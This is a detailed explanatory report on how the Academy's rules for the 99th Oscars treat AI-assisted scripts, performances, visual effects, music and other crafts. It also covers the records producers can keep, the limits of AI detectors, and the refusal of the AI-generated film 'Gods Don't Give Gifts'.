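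Copyright is stricter than the Academy's wording in one respect. Under the US Copyright Office's approach, prompting alone never makes someone the author of a generated passage, whereas the Academy hasn't expressly excluded authorship by prompting. Copyright is much looser in another respect, because it applies to each part of a work separately. A writer who includes some AI-generated pages keeps the copyright in the rest, and the Office has told applicants since 2023 to disclaim any generated material that is more than trivial. The Academy, however, has to accept or reject a script as a whole, and copyright law has no threshold for how much generated material would disqualify one.

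### One script at six levels of AI use

Suppose a Norwegian screenwriter is writing an original drama about a ferry pilot who covers up a collision in 1953. A studio with a WGA contract has hired her, will shoot the film in English, and consents to all her uses of AI. The table shows whether each use, on its own, would likely leave the finished script human-authored.

| Use of AI | Academy: is the script human-authored? | WGA: is it literary material? | Copyright: what is she the author of? |
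|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Yes | Yes | The whole script |
| Brainstorming | Probably. Uncertain if the software supplied most of the plot | Yes | The whole script, as far as she wrote it in her own words |
| Translation into English | Uncertain, but probably yes | Yes | Her Norwegian script and what survives of it in English. Probably not the new phrasing |
| Polishing dialogue | Probably. Uncertain if the software replaced many lines | Yes | Everything except lines that the software substantially rewrote. The boundary is uncertain |
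| A generated scene that she rewrites | Uncertain, but probably yes | Yes | The other scenes and her own changes to this one |
| A generated draft that she edits | Probably not. Uncertain after very heavy rewriting | Yes, but uncertain if she barely changes it | Her changes and any creative rearrangement |

If a screenwriter researching a script asks a chatbot how a ferry's radar worked in 1953, the answer does not make the chatbot a co-author, just as it would not make a librarian one.

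In brainstorming, she asks the chatbot for twenty ways the collision might come to light and picks the eleventh. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, so the chatbot's suggestion doesn't weaken her claim to the pages she writes. Screenwriters may see it differently, because a clever plot is a large part of what they admire in a script, and their union has a separate "Story by" credit for it. One borrowed twist is unlikely to matter, but a committee could reasonably hesitate to call the script human-authored if the chatbot had worked out the whole cover-up.

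A screenplay that a person writes in Norwegian and AI translates into English is a hard case, because software has chosen every English word the actors speak. Anyone who requires a human to have written every word would reject the script. If authorship is judged by substance, it should pass, since the writer created the scenes, the characters and the meaning of each line, and she can reduce the doubt by revising the English herself. The problem would disappear if the studio shot the film in Norwegian and used AI only to make a reading copy for American executives.

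A screenwriter might paste a flat exchange of dialogue into an AI tool and ask for a sharper version. This begins as the kind of assistance that the Copyright Office accepts, but at some point the software is writing new jokes rather than improving hers. A committee would have no reason to worry about a few lines. But if she revised all 110 pages of her script this way, perhaps few of the final lines would still be hers, even though she wrote the first draft of every one.

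The software generates a three-page scene in which the pilot lies to an official inquiry, and the screenwriter rewrites it until only the order of the questions and a few answers remain. Hollywood has long used uncredited writers to fix scenes like this, and the Academy has still given awards to the credited writers. That practice partly supports accepting her screenplay as human-authored, but uncredited writers are also human, so the Academy could always call the result human-authored, whoever wrote which page.

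A writer might give an AI model a two-page outline, get back a full script, then cut a subplot, reorder the second act and rewrite a third of the dialogue. An editor who did this much to a novelist's manuscript would deserve thanks in the acknowledgements, but wouldn't be the author. If the writer kept rewriting until almost nothing of the draft was left, she would have a good claim to authorship, but nobody can say in advance how much rewriting that would take.

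The WGA's answers hardly vary because the contract protects the writer's pay and credit at every level. If she hadn't asked for consent, even the research could have breached the contract. Article 72 doesn't specify whether a script written with unapproved AI would still count as literary material.

### Adaptations and quoted chatbots

The Academy's human-authored condition applies to both writing awards, for adapted and original screenplays. It covers the screenplay but not its source, so someone who adapts an AI-generated novel in their own words seems to be eligible for the adapted award. Their eligibility is less certain if they copy the novel's dialogue, as adapters often do, because software would then have written much of the screenplay.

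Under the WGA's Article 72, generated text that nobody has published or otherwise exploited can't be source material, so a script developed from it would count for credit purposes as the writer's own work, not an adaptation. Studios have also promised not to get around this rule by publishing generated text. The Academy can differ from the WGA on which scripts are original. It put *Barbie* (2023) in the adapted category, whereas the WGA nominated it as an original screenplay.

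Conversely, a studio could use software to turn a human-written novel into a script. The story, the characters and many of the lines would come from the novelist, who would keep the copyright in whatever was recognisably from the book. But an adapted-screenplay award is for the work of adapting, and the software would have done that work by selecting what to cut, combine and show. The script should therefore be ineligible. It would probably be ineligible even if the novelist had used the software on her own book, though she could fairly object that nearly every sentence in the script came from her.

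A human-written screenplay about AI usually qualifies. Spike Jonze won the original screenplay award for *Her* (2013), in which a man falls in love with an operating system, and Jonze wrote the system's lines himself. Suppose another writer wants the machine to sound authentic, so they put the hero's questions to a real chatbot and copy its replies into the script word for word. Those lines aren't human-authored, and if the rule is read as requiring a human to have written every word, they would make the screenplay ineligible.

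It would be silly to disqualify a screenplay over two pages of chatbot replies. Screenwriters quote songs, news broadcasts and court records without losing their claim to authorship, and the writer here chose the replies for what they reveal about the hero. Copyright law would leave the chatbot's lines unprotected and the rest of the script unaffected, while the WGA would accept the whole script if the studio had consented. The comparison with quotation gets weaker as the chatbot's part grows. Tina Satter's film *Reality* (2023) shows that a writer can build a whole script from other people's words, since most of its dialogue comes from the transcript of an FBI interrogation, but humans spoke that dialogue. If a chatbot had half the lines in a two-character film, the committee would find it hard to decide whether the screenplay was human-authored.

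### Whether anyone can draw the line

A producer might point to the uncertain entries in the table and object that nobody can define where human authorship ends. AI use varies by degree, so any cut-off will separate two scripts that are nearly the same. After ten drafts, the writer may not remember which phrases came from the software. Two committees could also read the same drafts and disagree, so a nomination could depend on which one reviewed the script.

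Screenwriters already judge the authorship of each other's work in disputes over credits. When several writers have worked on a film and one of them disputes the proposed credits, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) holds an arbitration. Under the procedure in its 2023 contract, the studio hands over the script, all available material by the writers involved and all available source material. A special committee of writers may investigate and hold hearings. The arbitration committee has 21 business days to decide, or ten in an emergency, and both the studio and the writers must accept its decision.

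Under the union's credits manual, a later writer generally needs to have contributed more than a third of a screenplay to share the credit, or more than half if the screenplay was an original one. Arbiters judge this by weighing the structure, scenes, characters and dialogue rather than by counting lines. People complain about their decisions, but those decisions have determined credits and a great deal of money for decades. The Academy could adopt a similar threshold, such as requiring that people contributed at least nine-tenths of a screenplay by the same measures. Any such number would be arbitrary, as the union's one-third is.

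This answers the objection about vagueness fairly well but does less to solve the problem of evidence. In an arbitration, rival writers want the credit, so they have good reason to produce their drafts and challenge each other's claims. No rival claims credit for pages generated by software, and the studio that supplied or approved those pages wants the nomination as much as the writer does. Unless a colleague speaks up, the committee may hear only from people who would benefit from a finding that the script is human-authored.

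## AI in visual effects, music, editing and the other categories

The other 18 awards have no human-only rule. Under Rule Two, the use of AI tools in these categories neither helps nor harms a film's chances, but members still consider human authorship when judging.

Under the rule, a member comparing the sound in two war films shouldn't mark one down just because its explosions are AI-generated. She should weigh how far people shaped the sound against how good it is, but the rule doesn't explain how to measure human involvement or how much weight to give it. It also doesn't specify whose authorship counts. The award is for sound, but the rule refers to "choosing which movie to award", so she might vote against the sound team because of AI-generated images they had nothing to do with.

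The A.V. Club's *Academy decides members must actually watch films before voting in category* complained that the Academy had "said a whole lot of nothing". That is a little harsh, since members now know not to punish a film merely for using AI, but the Academy's wording is little help in a close case. In October 2026 Lynette Howell Taylor, the Academy's president, told Variety that a human-driven workflow must be at the core of a film, according to a summary on the Chinese site ifeng. Rushfield (2026) reported in *First Look* that a group convened by the producer Kathleen Kennedy has endorsed "human-controlled AI". Both phrases may set a lower standard than authorship, because a supervisor can control a process without creating much.

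Voters know more about the nominees than they used to, but nobody has to tell them what software the nominees used. In the final round, voters must watch every nominated film in a category and declare on a form what they saw outside the Academy's online screening room, according to OPB's *Oscar voters actually need to watch the nominated movies now* (2025). Final ballots now name the nominees in every category, while in most categories they used to name only the film, according to TheWrap's *New Oscars Rule*.

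### How common AI is in film production

Binns, of RMIT University in Australia, and Thomas, of the University of Queensland, argue that most mainstream films already use AI, usually where audiences can't see it. Their examples include scheduling shoots, dubbing, cleaning up audio, and working out from a script what a production will need.

Much of the AI in these categories is machine learning, software that learns patterns from data, which is older and broader than generative AI. Binns said in RMIT's *Oscars to prohibit AI-generated content, but most mainstream films already use it* (2026) that Adobe Premiere, DaVinci Resolve and Maya, standard programs for editing, colour and animation, all have machine learning built in, and that this isn't generative AI. Software that finds every shot of one actor or separates a voice from traffic noise sorts material a crew recorded, while a generative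 tool would make a new shot or voice. The difference is less clear when software repairs a bad recording by generating the missing sound.

If machine learning counts as AI, Binns and Thomas are almost certainly right, since few productions avoid all of these programs. It is much harder to tell how many films use generative AI, the only kind the Academy has the right to ask about.

The most detailed recent figures come from Animum, a digital arts school, which surveyed and interviewed 100 professionals at film and games companies, including ILM, Netflix and Ubisoft, about their own and their studios' use of AI. According to Sostav's *Только 17% крупных кино- и игровых студий используют ИИ в производстве* (2026), 63% used AI in their work, but only 17% of large studios used it directly in production, and 15% of respondents worked at studios that banned generative AI completely. The most common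 uses were technical chores and writing code, so the 63% includes people whose AI work never appeared on screen. The 17% figure is less reliable because it comes from employees, some of whom may work at the same studio, and it combines film and games studios. Only 10% thought the technology was the main obstacle, while 57% named intellectual property and the law. Use could therefore grow quickly if the legal risks shrink.

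The International Documentary Association (IDA) and its partners surveyed 146 documentary filmmakers online in March and early April 2025. IDA's *[Preliminary Findings] Filmmaker Survey Generative AI and Documentary Film* (2025) covers their familiarity with generative AI, their concerns and how they intended to use it. Intentions are a poor guide to how many finished documentaries contain generated material. Broader surveys of creative workers disagree widely. Creative Bloq contrasted one by the company Envato, in which nearly half of creative professionals used AI tools daily, with another suggesting that 3D artists were avoiding AI generators.

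Netflix revealed in October 2026 that it had used AI in about 300 titles, according to ANMTV's *Netflix revela uso de inteligência artificial em cerca de 300 títulos* (2026). That is a large number, but it doesn't show how many were films or what AI did in each. In McKinsey's *Lights, camera, algorithm*, the consultant Alec Wrubel said that AI had most effect on cost and productivity before filming, in work such as storyboards, budgets and shot planning, "because it doesn't directly affect the pixels that end up on screen". AI therefore seems common in supporting work and less common in the finished picture, though nobody in these surveys counted finished features.

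### Visual effects

*Dune: Part Two* (2024), which won the visual effects Oscar, used machine learning to turn characters' eyes blue. For *Here* (2024), Robert Zemeckis used Metaphysic's software to make Tom Hanks and Robin Wright look younger in real time during the shoot. More recent films use generative AI more openly. *La IA al asalto del cine comercial* (Sánchez, 2026) lists *Ramayana* and *Young Washington* among the commercial films that use it. Some effects companies use AI mainly to try out ideas. The chief technology officer of Milk VFX told VFX Voice that AI was wrong often enough to remind him to keep thinking.

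The visual effects rule explicitly mentions human work. Under the Academy's *Special Rules for the Visual Effects Award* (2024), the executive committee judged "artistry, skill, fidelity, and technical achievement". A year later, in the 98th rules, the Academy changed this to "human artistry and skill". The phrase is still a standard for judging effects and does not determine whether a film is eligible.

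The term "technical achievement" fits awkwardly with the idea that tools don't help a film's chances. A team that trains its own model to track thousands of eyes has surely made a technical achievement, and voters will want to reward it. The sensible reading is that people earn credit for building or mastering a tool, but a film earns none just for using one. Up to four people can be nominated for a film, and they must be principally responsible for the effects, so an executive who merely ordered generated shots from a supplier couldn't be nominated.

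Visual effects voters get far more information than most other Oscar voters. The executive committee chooses up to 20 films and asks each team for a three-minute video on exactly what it created. Ten films go on to an event called the bake-off, where branch members see a ten-minute reel of finished effects and a three-minute before-and-after reel from each, and get written descriptions of how each team worked.

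For the 99th awards, every Academy member must watch the before-and-after reels to vote in the final round. The Academy didn't present this as an AI measure, and Lang, of the animation site Cartoon Brew, compared it to the stricter viewing duties in other crafts. Watching the reels could still help voters judge human authorship, because they follow shots from raw footage to the finished picture. If a team made a shot entirely off the set, the reel can start from storyboards or concept art. But the team chooses which shots to include. The rule also requires the reel to show only two stages of the work and doesn't require a list of software, so a painted skyline and an AI-generated one might look the same in both stages.

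The first cut in visual effects for the 99th awards has already happened. Lang (2026) reports in *Laika's 'Wildwood' Makes The Oscars Visual Effects Top 20* that Variety named the 20 films, which include *The Odyssey*, *Dune: Part Three* and one animated film, *Wildwood*. The Academy doesn't publish this list and did not confirm Variety's version, according to Sky TG24's *Oscar 2027, Variety svela i 20 film in corsa* (2026). If the committee dropped a film because software had done most of the work, the public wouldn't find out.

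### Editing and sound

AI tools can now produce a first pass at an edit, choosing takes and putting them in order. Assistant editors have long done similar work, and nobody thinks less of the editor who then recuts the film. The editing rule requires only that nominees hold a principal editing credit. Voters receive a list of films but no reel or account of the editing, so they can't tell whether an editor rebuilt an AI-generated cut or barely changed it.

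The sound rules describe the human jobs in more detail. A supervising sound editor must be the "primary creative decision maker" for the sound editing team and must approve the effects and where they go. The mixers who combine dialogue, music and effects must have been present for all creative decisions. None of them needs to have made each sound by hand. If software generates the creak of a ship from a written description, the sound editor can still choose, alter and place it.

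Members of the Sound Branch hear a reel of up to ten minutes from each of ten shortlisted films. The reel must match the released soundtrack, so members can't hear what noise was removed from the dialogue or tell whether a person or a program removed it. Such a reel wouldn't have revealed the AI corrections to the Hungarian dialogue in *The Brutalist*.

### Original score and song

Software can now generate an orchestral cue or a whole song from a written prompt. The music rules come close to an eligibility test for such music, although they were not written with it in mind. A score must be written specifically for the film by the composers who submit it. It must make up at least 35% of the music in the film, although a composer who falls short can write to the Music Branch's executive committee to request an exception. The committee must reject a score that has lost its impact because the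 film relies mostly on songs or on music the composer didn't write for it.

Only the principal composers or songwriters "responsible for the conception and execution of the work as a whole" can win. Someone who typed a request and accepted the result would struggle to show that they had executed the work. A composer who wrote the themes and used AI to orchestrate them has a better claim, since composers have long relied on human orchestrators. In cases between these two, the committee would have to decide whether generated music counts as the composer's own or somebody else's, and the rules don't cover music that has no composer.

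An original song needs both words and music written for the film, so a songwriter who set AI-generated lyrics to their own melody would have a doubtful claim to the award. Using AI in the singing is a separate matter, because the award is for writing the song. *Emilia Pérez* won the song award in 2025 although, according to Duke University, it used Respeecher to extend one lead actress's vocal range.

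The committee gets more paperwork than the voters do. Entrants supply a list of every piece of music in the film. If other composers contributed to a score, all of them must sign a letter explaining who did what. A music generator can't sign such a letter. Branch members watch the films, or clips showing the songs, and judge the music only as it appears there.

### Production design, makeup and live action shorts

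Productions increasingly film actors in front of large screens that show a digital background, and AI may generate those backgrounds. Designers can also use AI for early pictures of a set. The production design award is for the designer and set decorator primarily responsible for the design and its execution. If a film's surroundings are largely digital, the branch may also consider the designer most responsible for them. The branch may give more weight to design than to execution, which favours a designer who draws a city and has software fill in the windows much more than one who asks AI for "a ruined Gothic station" and picks the best result.

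The branch meets before nominations to rule on eligibility, but its members don't receive a before-and-after reel. *The Brutalist* shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI or an artist made an image. Its editor said the production had used AI to generate some architectural images. The director replied that artists had drawn them by hand and that the production designer's team had not used AI for the buildings.

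The rules for two categories exclude a lot of generated work without mentioning AI. Makeup and hairstyling covers only physical changes to a human performer, so wrinkles added by software don't count. A live action short must come "primarily" from practical photography of physical actors, props, sets and locations, so a mostly generated short would not qualify.

### Directing and Best Picture

The directing rule doesn't define directing. Members of the Directors Branch get a list of films and vote for up to five. Directors have always relied on other people to light, act and build what they ask for, so a director who chooses among generated storyboards is doing a familiar job. Someone who made a film alone by prompting every shot could make much the same argument, and the rule doesn't clearly exclude them. Voters would have to decide whether choosing shots that nobody performed or photographed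 was directing.

For Best Picture, the nominees are up to three producers who did most of the producing, and the Producers Guild of America checks their claims. All Academy members can vote on the nominations. They have to judge human authorship across the entire film, although the producers may not have written, designed or filmed any of it. Members could disagree about whether a brilliant human performance outweighs an AI-generated city.

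### A film with generated streets and a partly generated score

Suppose a live-action drama about the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 has a human cast and a human-written script. The production designer draws the main square, and AI generates the surrounding streets for a screen behind the actors. The composer writes 40 minutes of music, then uses AI to generate another 30 minutes from his themes. Suppose also, for the table, that the film meets the ordinary release and paperwork requirements and that the craft rules from the 98th Oscars still apply where the Academy announced no change.

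| Category | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acting and writing | Open | People performed the roles and wrote the script |
| Visual effects | Open | Voters may give the team less credit for the generated streets |
| Production design | Open | The designer drew the main setting. The branch would have more doubts if software had designed everything |
| Cinematography, editing and sound | Open | The AI backgrounds and music don't affect eligibility |
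| Original score | Uncertain | The committee must decide how to treat the 30 generated minutes |
| Original song | Open | A song that people wrote for the film can compete separately from the score |
| Casting, costume design, makeup and hairstyling | Open | The work was for human actors. Only physical makeup counts |
| Directing and Best Picture | Open | Members decide how much the generated material matters |
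| Animated and documentary features | Barred | The film is a live-action drama, whether or not it uses AI |

If the committee counts only the music that the composer wrote, his share is 57%, above the 35% minimum. It could still find that the generated music had weakened the score too much. If he had written only 20 of the 70 minutes, his share would be about 29%, and he would need either an exception or a committee willing to treat the generated music as his. His sketches and dated music files would then be important evidence, because the finished soundtrack wouldn't show which minutes he wrote.

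## Submitting a film and documenting human work

The best evidence of who did what on a film is created while people are writing, shooting and editing it. If the Academy has questions, it will probably ask them after the producer has entered the film. A producer therefore has to keep drafts, contracts and recordings without knowing whether anyone will ask for them.

### The 99th Oscars calendar

A film first needs a qualifying theatrical run. Under the rules for the 98th Academy Awards, it had to play for at least seven consecutive days at one commercial cinema in one of six American metropolitan areas, such as Los Angeles or Atlanta. It needed three screenings a day, with at least one starting between 6 and 10 p.m., and its distributor couldn't stream or broadcast it before the run.

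The producer or distributor also fills in the Oscars Submission Form online. According to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *FAQ*, which predates the AI rules, entry is free and the form collects credits and details of the film's distribution and exhibition. For the 98th awards, everyone with a "producer" or "produced by" credit had to sign the form.

Films that opened in the first half of 2026 had to be submitted by 17 September and later ones by 12 November, according to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Submissions*. Best Picture has extra requirements, which last year included a wider release and a confidential form showing that the film met two of four inclusion standards, according to the Academy's *Oscars Submission Forms Due November 13 for 98th Oscars*. For international films, the press release gave a deadline of 30 September, but the submission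 site gives 22 October, perhaps because the Academy extended it.

On 23 November the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences released its lists of eligible animated, documentary and international features. The animated list has a record 38 films, some of which still need a qualifying release, according to Inquisitr's *Academy lists Toy Story 5 among record 38 animated Oscar contenders* (2026). *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, which the Academy reportedly ruled ineligible, isn't on the Academy's animated list, *99th Academy Awards* (2026). The documentary list has 190 films, according to Cinema Tropical's *For Your Consideration*.

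Producers can settle some doubts before a list appears. *Coyote vs. Acme* mixes live action with animation, and people had wondered for months whether it could compete as an animated feature. Spake (2026) reported in *Academy Clears Coyote vs. Acme For Best Animated Feature Consideration* that the Academy approved it in October. A producer could ask just as early about a performance or a script, though the May announcement didn't give a procedure for doing so.

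Preliminary voting, which produces the shortlists in some categories, starts on 7 December, according to the Academy's *The Academy and ABC Announce Show Dates for 99th and 100th Oscars*. Acting and writing have no shortlists, so members first vote on them in January. The later dates in the table come from TheWrap's *Academy Sets 2027 and 2028 Oscars Dates* and, for final voting, Particle.news' *Academy Sets 2027–28 Oscar Dates*.

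| Date | Stage | How AI use could come up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 31 December 2026 | Qualifying runs | Audiences, critics and rival campaigns see the film and its credits |
| 17 September or 12 November | General entry, animated feature and Best Picture forms due | The producer can volunteer information, and staff can query the credits |
| 14 October and 4 November | Song and score forms due | The music committee can ask who wrote what |
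| 23 November | Three eligibility lists published | The Academy can leave a film off |
| 7 to 11 December | Preliminary voting | Members can report doubts about a film they have watched |
| 15 December | Shortlists announced | Journalists look more closely at the films that remain |
| 8 to 10 January 2027 | Bake-offs for casting, makeup and hairstyling, sound, and visual effects | Members see or hear selected work |
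| 11 to 15 January | Nominations voting | Members vote on performances and scripts for the first time |
| 21 January | Nominations announced | Press attention increases, and former crew members may speak up |
| 25 February to 4 March | Final voting | The Academy can still act on a late discovery |
| 14 March | Ceremony | |

For a performance or script entered on the last day, the Academy has 60 days, including Christmas, to ask questions before nominations voting opens. It can still act after voting opens if it has kept the powers it had last year.

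### What the Academy asks producers about AI

In its press release, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences reserves the right to ask about AI use but mentions no routine disclosure. Of the rules for the 99th Academy Awards, the Academy's *Rule Sixteen Special Rules for the International Feature Film Award* is the most detailed on submission materials. It requires online forms, a digital copy of the film, a full list of cast and credits, the director's biography and proof of release, among other things, but no statement about AI.

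The same rule requires the country or region submitting a film to confirm that its own citizens, residents or refugees largely had creative control. If a selection committee withholds accurate information about the crew or the credits, the film becomes ineligible. The Academy apparently chose not to write a similar duty and penalty into its AI provisions.

The Next Web's *The Academy has not banned AI from the Oscars* reported a much stricter system, in which producers must sign an "Affidavit of Human Origin" certifying that humans gave the credited performances and wrote the credited screenplays. It said a false statement could lead to disqualification. The article cites no Academy document. The affidavit doesn't appear in the press release, in Rule Sixteen or on the public page of the submission site, and Rottenberg didn't mention it in the Los Angeles Times.

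The affidavit is therefore unconfirmed. It could still be on the forms that producers see after they log in. But it would be the most important part of the AI rules, so it would be odd for the Academy to omit it from a press release that includes details as minor as the number of moderators at a question-and-answer session.

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences already collects some signatures. Producers signed last year's entry form so that they would all know the criteria, the deadlines and who could receive an award, not to attest that humans made the film. The signature required for music is closer to such an attestation. Guidance for the 96th awards let agents submit for composers and songwriters, but required the composers and songwriters to sign the form themselves to verify that the work was theirs. The Academy could easily ask screenwriters for the same signature.

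The Academy also learns about some AI use from the credits. Last year's entrants had to supply "full, complete and authentic screen credits", so a film that credited a voice-conversion company disclosed its involvement whether or not the producer filled in the optional disclosure form. Such a credit doesn't show what the company did, and a lot of software is never credited.

If the Academy has a question, it will probably contact the company representative who submitted the film. A useful reply would name the tools, the people who used them and the scenes or pages affected, and explain what a person did with the output. "AI assisted the creative process" would be too vague, because it could describe either a spelling correction or a generated screenplay.

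Producers have reasons both to volunteer information about AI use and to withhold it. Disclosure can prompt questions that might otherwise never arise, and some voters may mark a film down for using AI despite the neutral wording of Rule Two. But if a newspaper finds out first, producers can appear to have hidden even an innocent use. Most producers will probably say nothing about minor technical work. For a replica or a substantially altered performance, it makes more sense to tell the Academy early, while the people involved are still easy to reach.

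Disclosure could still become compulsory. In October the Academy's president, Lynette Howell Taylor, said the Academy must address copyright, transparency and disclosure when it makes AI rules, according to the Chinese site ifeng. A proposal from Duke University would go further by rating films on their AI use, so that awards bodies could state how much they accept. These ratings would first require collecting reliable information about every film.

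### Records that show who did the work

Since the Academy names no acceptable documents, the table covers records that a production can reasonably keep. Each one supports a fairly narrow claim.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts | How the script developed and when passages appeared | A writer can retype generated text, and anyone can change a computer's clock |
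| Writing contracts | Whom the production hired and what it let them do with AI | A promise not to use AI doesn't show that the writer kept it |
| Performer consents | What a performer agreed to, and when | A broad clause may not cover the change that the production later made |
| Set footage | That the actor played the scene | It doesn't show what software did to the performance afterwards |
| Raw recordings | How the actor sounded before any processing | A file labelled "raw" may be a cleaned copy or come from another take |
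| AI tool logs | What someone asked for, what came back and when | They omit other accounts and private phones |
| Signed file metadata | Which device or program signed a file, and whether the file has changed since | A camera can film a screen, and ordinary file conversion can remove the signature |

Messy drafts are the most convincing evidence that a person wrote a script. A writer who spends eight months on one usually leaves abandoned scenes, notes from a producer and a character whose name changes halfway through. If someone pastes in a generated draft, the file's history shows 110 pages added at once. But many honest writers also add whole scenes at once after writing them in a notebook or another program, so a sudden jump in length is a reason to ask about the draft, not proof that AI wrote it. A copy that the writer emailed to the studio at the time is better evidence than a date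 on the writer's own laptop, because the writer can't easily alter the studio's copy.

For a performance, the production needs to be able to trace the finished film back to the original recordings. If the Academy asks about a line of dialogue, the editor's project file shows which take was used and its timecode, a running clock that the camera and sound recorder normally share. The production can then find the original picture and sound and play them beside the finished version. If the actor re-recorded the line later, the production needs the recording from that session instead. This takes minutes if the files are in order, but it may be impossible if the production company deleted the raw sound to save on storage.

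AI logs can hurt an honest writer as well as help one. A screenwriter who asked a chatbot 300 questions about ferry radar will have a much longer log than one who asked once for a complete script, so someone has to read what the software produced and compare it with the screenplay. A copy of the log from the company that runs the software is more reliable than one the writer exports as a document, which is easy to edit.

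Signed metadata is the most technical of these records. When a camera or editing program saves a file, it can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the contents, record details such as the device, the time and the edits, and sign all of this with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and recalculate the fingerprint, which will no longer match if even one frame has changed.

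The check shows that the file is intact, but it can't show that the events in front of the camera were real or that an editor described every change honestly. The Next Web suggested that embedding labels in generated video could make claims of human origin verifiable. Such labels would help catch careless users but wouldn't stop somebody who removed them. Most older footage also has no signature, so a missing AI label is weak evidence that a film was made without AI.

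### What AI detectors can add

A committee without good records might run the script through an AI detector, a program that estimates whether software wrote a text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one on human and AI-generated passages of different genres and lengths. Pangram, a commercial detector, did best, rarely flagging human writing as AI or missing AI writing. It was also the only one that could keep false alarms to 0.5% or less without becoming worse at catching AI text.

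Experienced readers can also be good at detecting AI-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge 300 non-fiction articles. The majority verdict of five frequent users was wrong about only one article, outperforming most of the automated detectors in the study. Members of the Writers Branch who know chatbots well might be similarly good at spotting generated dialogue, but neither study tested screenplays, and newer models have since replaced the ones that produced the texts.

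Video is harder to check. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video that had circulated online, along with audio and images. Open-source detectors scored 50% lower on these videos than on earlier test sets, by a standard measure of how well they separate real from fake. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

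Even a perfect detector could not determine whether a performance or screenplay is eligible under the Academy's rules. Software changed much of Joe Pesci's face in *The Irishman*, so a video detector might correctly report manipulation in a performance that should be eligible. A text detector might flag every page of a script that a person wrote in Norwegian and AI translated into English, although the writer would probably still count as its author. A script might also pass the text detector even if its writer took the whole plot from a chatbot and put it into their own words.

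False accusations are also a problem and can be common even with a fairly accurate detector. Suppose AI wrote 20 of 200 competing scripts, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 18 AI scripts and 9 human ones, so a third of the flagged scripts would be human work.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written scripts | 18 | 2 | 20 |
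| Human-written scripts | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

The detector flags 27 scripts, but humans wrote nine of them, so a third of its flags are wrong. That share is much higher than the 5% error rate because the error rate applies to all the human-written scripts, which far outnumber the AI-written ones. If AI had written only four of the 200 scripts, the same detector would flag about 13, and humans would have written roughly three-quarters of those.

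A better detector would change this a lot. With 20 AI-written scripts and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the committee could expect about one false accusation alongside 18 correct ones. But it would need to know that the detector was that accurate on screenplays, which have short lines and repetitive scene headings. It would also have to test each script as a whole, because if it checked a 110-page human-written script page by page with a 5% error rate, it should expect five or six flagged pages. A second detector would help less than it might seem, because both programs may misclassify the same plain or formulaic writing.

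The Caine Prize for African Writing faced this problem in the autumn of 2026, after the Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Kundizeza had won with "The Blue Fighter". The Atlantic reported that Pangram had classified the entire story as AI-generated, except for an excerpt from someone else's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI. The organisers interviewed him, analysed the metadata of his drafts and let the award stand (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*).

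Pangram's good results in tests don't show that the organisers were wrong. Even a very low error rate produces some false accusations when people scan enough stories, and the organisers had evidence about how this one was produced, while the detector analysed only the finished text. The prize now requires a writer's consent before anyone scans an entry, according to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026). A detector result could be a fair reason for the Academy to ask for drafts, but it would be a poor reason to reject a screenplay without looking at them.

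### How failures come to light

A producer can answer every question honestly and still be wrong, because outside companies do some of the work on a film. Suppose a sound company must repair twelve lines ruined by traffic noise. The actor is abroad, so an engineer clones the actor's voice and uses the clone for the lines without telling the producer. The producer's records show an ordinary dialogue repair. The cloning might be discovered when the actor hears the film, the company publicizes the job, or the engineer gives an interview.

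A film's use of AI could realistically come out in an interview. The editor of *The Brutalist* described its AI voice work himself. That film and *Emilia Pérez* had both won Golden Globes before their use of AI was widely known, according to eWeek's *Oscars Set New AI Disclosure as Generative Tech Creeps Into Filmmaking*. Productions can reduce the risk of being surprised by such a revelation by requiring suppliers to report generative AI in writing, pass the same duty on to their subcontractors, and hand over the original files with the finished work. A supplier can still break the contract.

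Missing consent papers are usually easier to fix. If the production has lost the contract of an actor who willingly played a role, the actor can confirm having consented and has a reason to help, since a nomination is at stake. The serious cases involve somebody who objects or has died, or a double hired for a day whose movements ended up in a digital character. The double or the person who objects may complain to a union or a journalist. A consent form signed after the premiere would also be awkward, since it might show that the production changed the performance without asking first.

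A screenwriter's secret use of AI is the hardest violation to detect. The writer may have used a private account, deleted the log and retyped the pages. Unless a co-writer or assistant knows, or an early draft still contains chatbot text offering to make the scene more suspenseful, the Academy may never have a reason to ask. If it did ask, the writer's inability to explain why a scene changed between drafts could be more revealing than the files.

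The withdrawal deadline makes late discoveries harder to handle. Last year a producer could withdraw a film only until 1 December, and doing so could put future eligibility at risk. The rules also allowed no appeals. A producer who learns about a cloned voice in January could tell the Academy and perhaps lose an actor's nomination, or say nothing and hope the engineer stays silent too.

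## The refusal of the AI-generated film "Gods Don't Give Gifts"

Generative AI made every image in the science fiction film *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, and its makers advertised their use of AI. Fable Studios, the AI company that produced it, sought the Oscar for animated feature. The Academy reportedly refused the film under a definition of animation that is a year older than the acting and writing rules.

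### The entry and the refusal

Zack London, the director, became known for science fiction shorts that he posted online as Gossip Goblin. His first feature tells four stories set on a declining future Earth. London said that about 31 people worked on it and that the team worked 60-hour weeks for a year, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). Human actors performed all the voices. London wrote the film with Jacob Batchelor, and its producer, Edward Saatchi, calls the narrative human-made.

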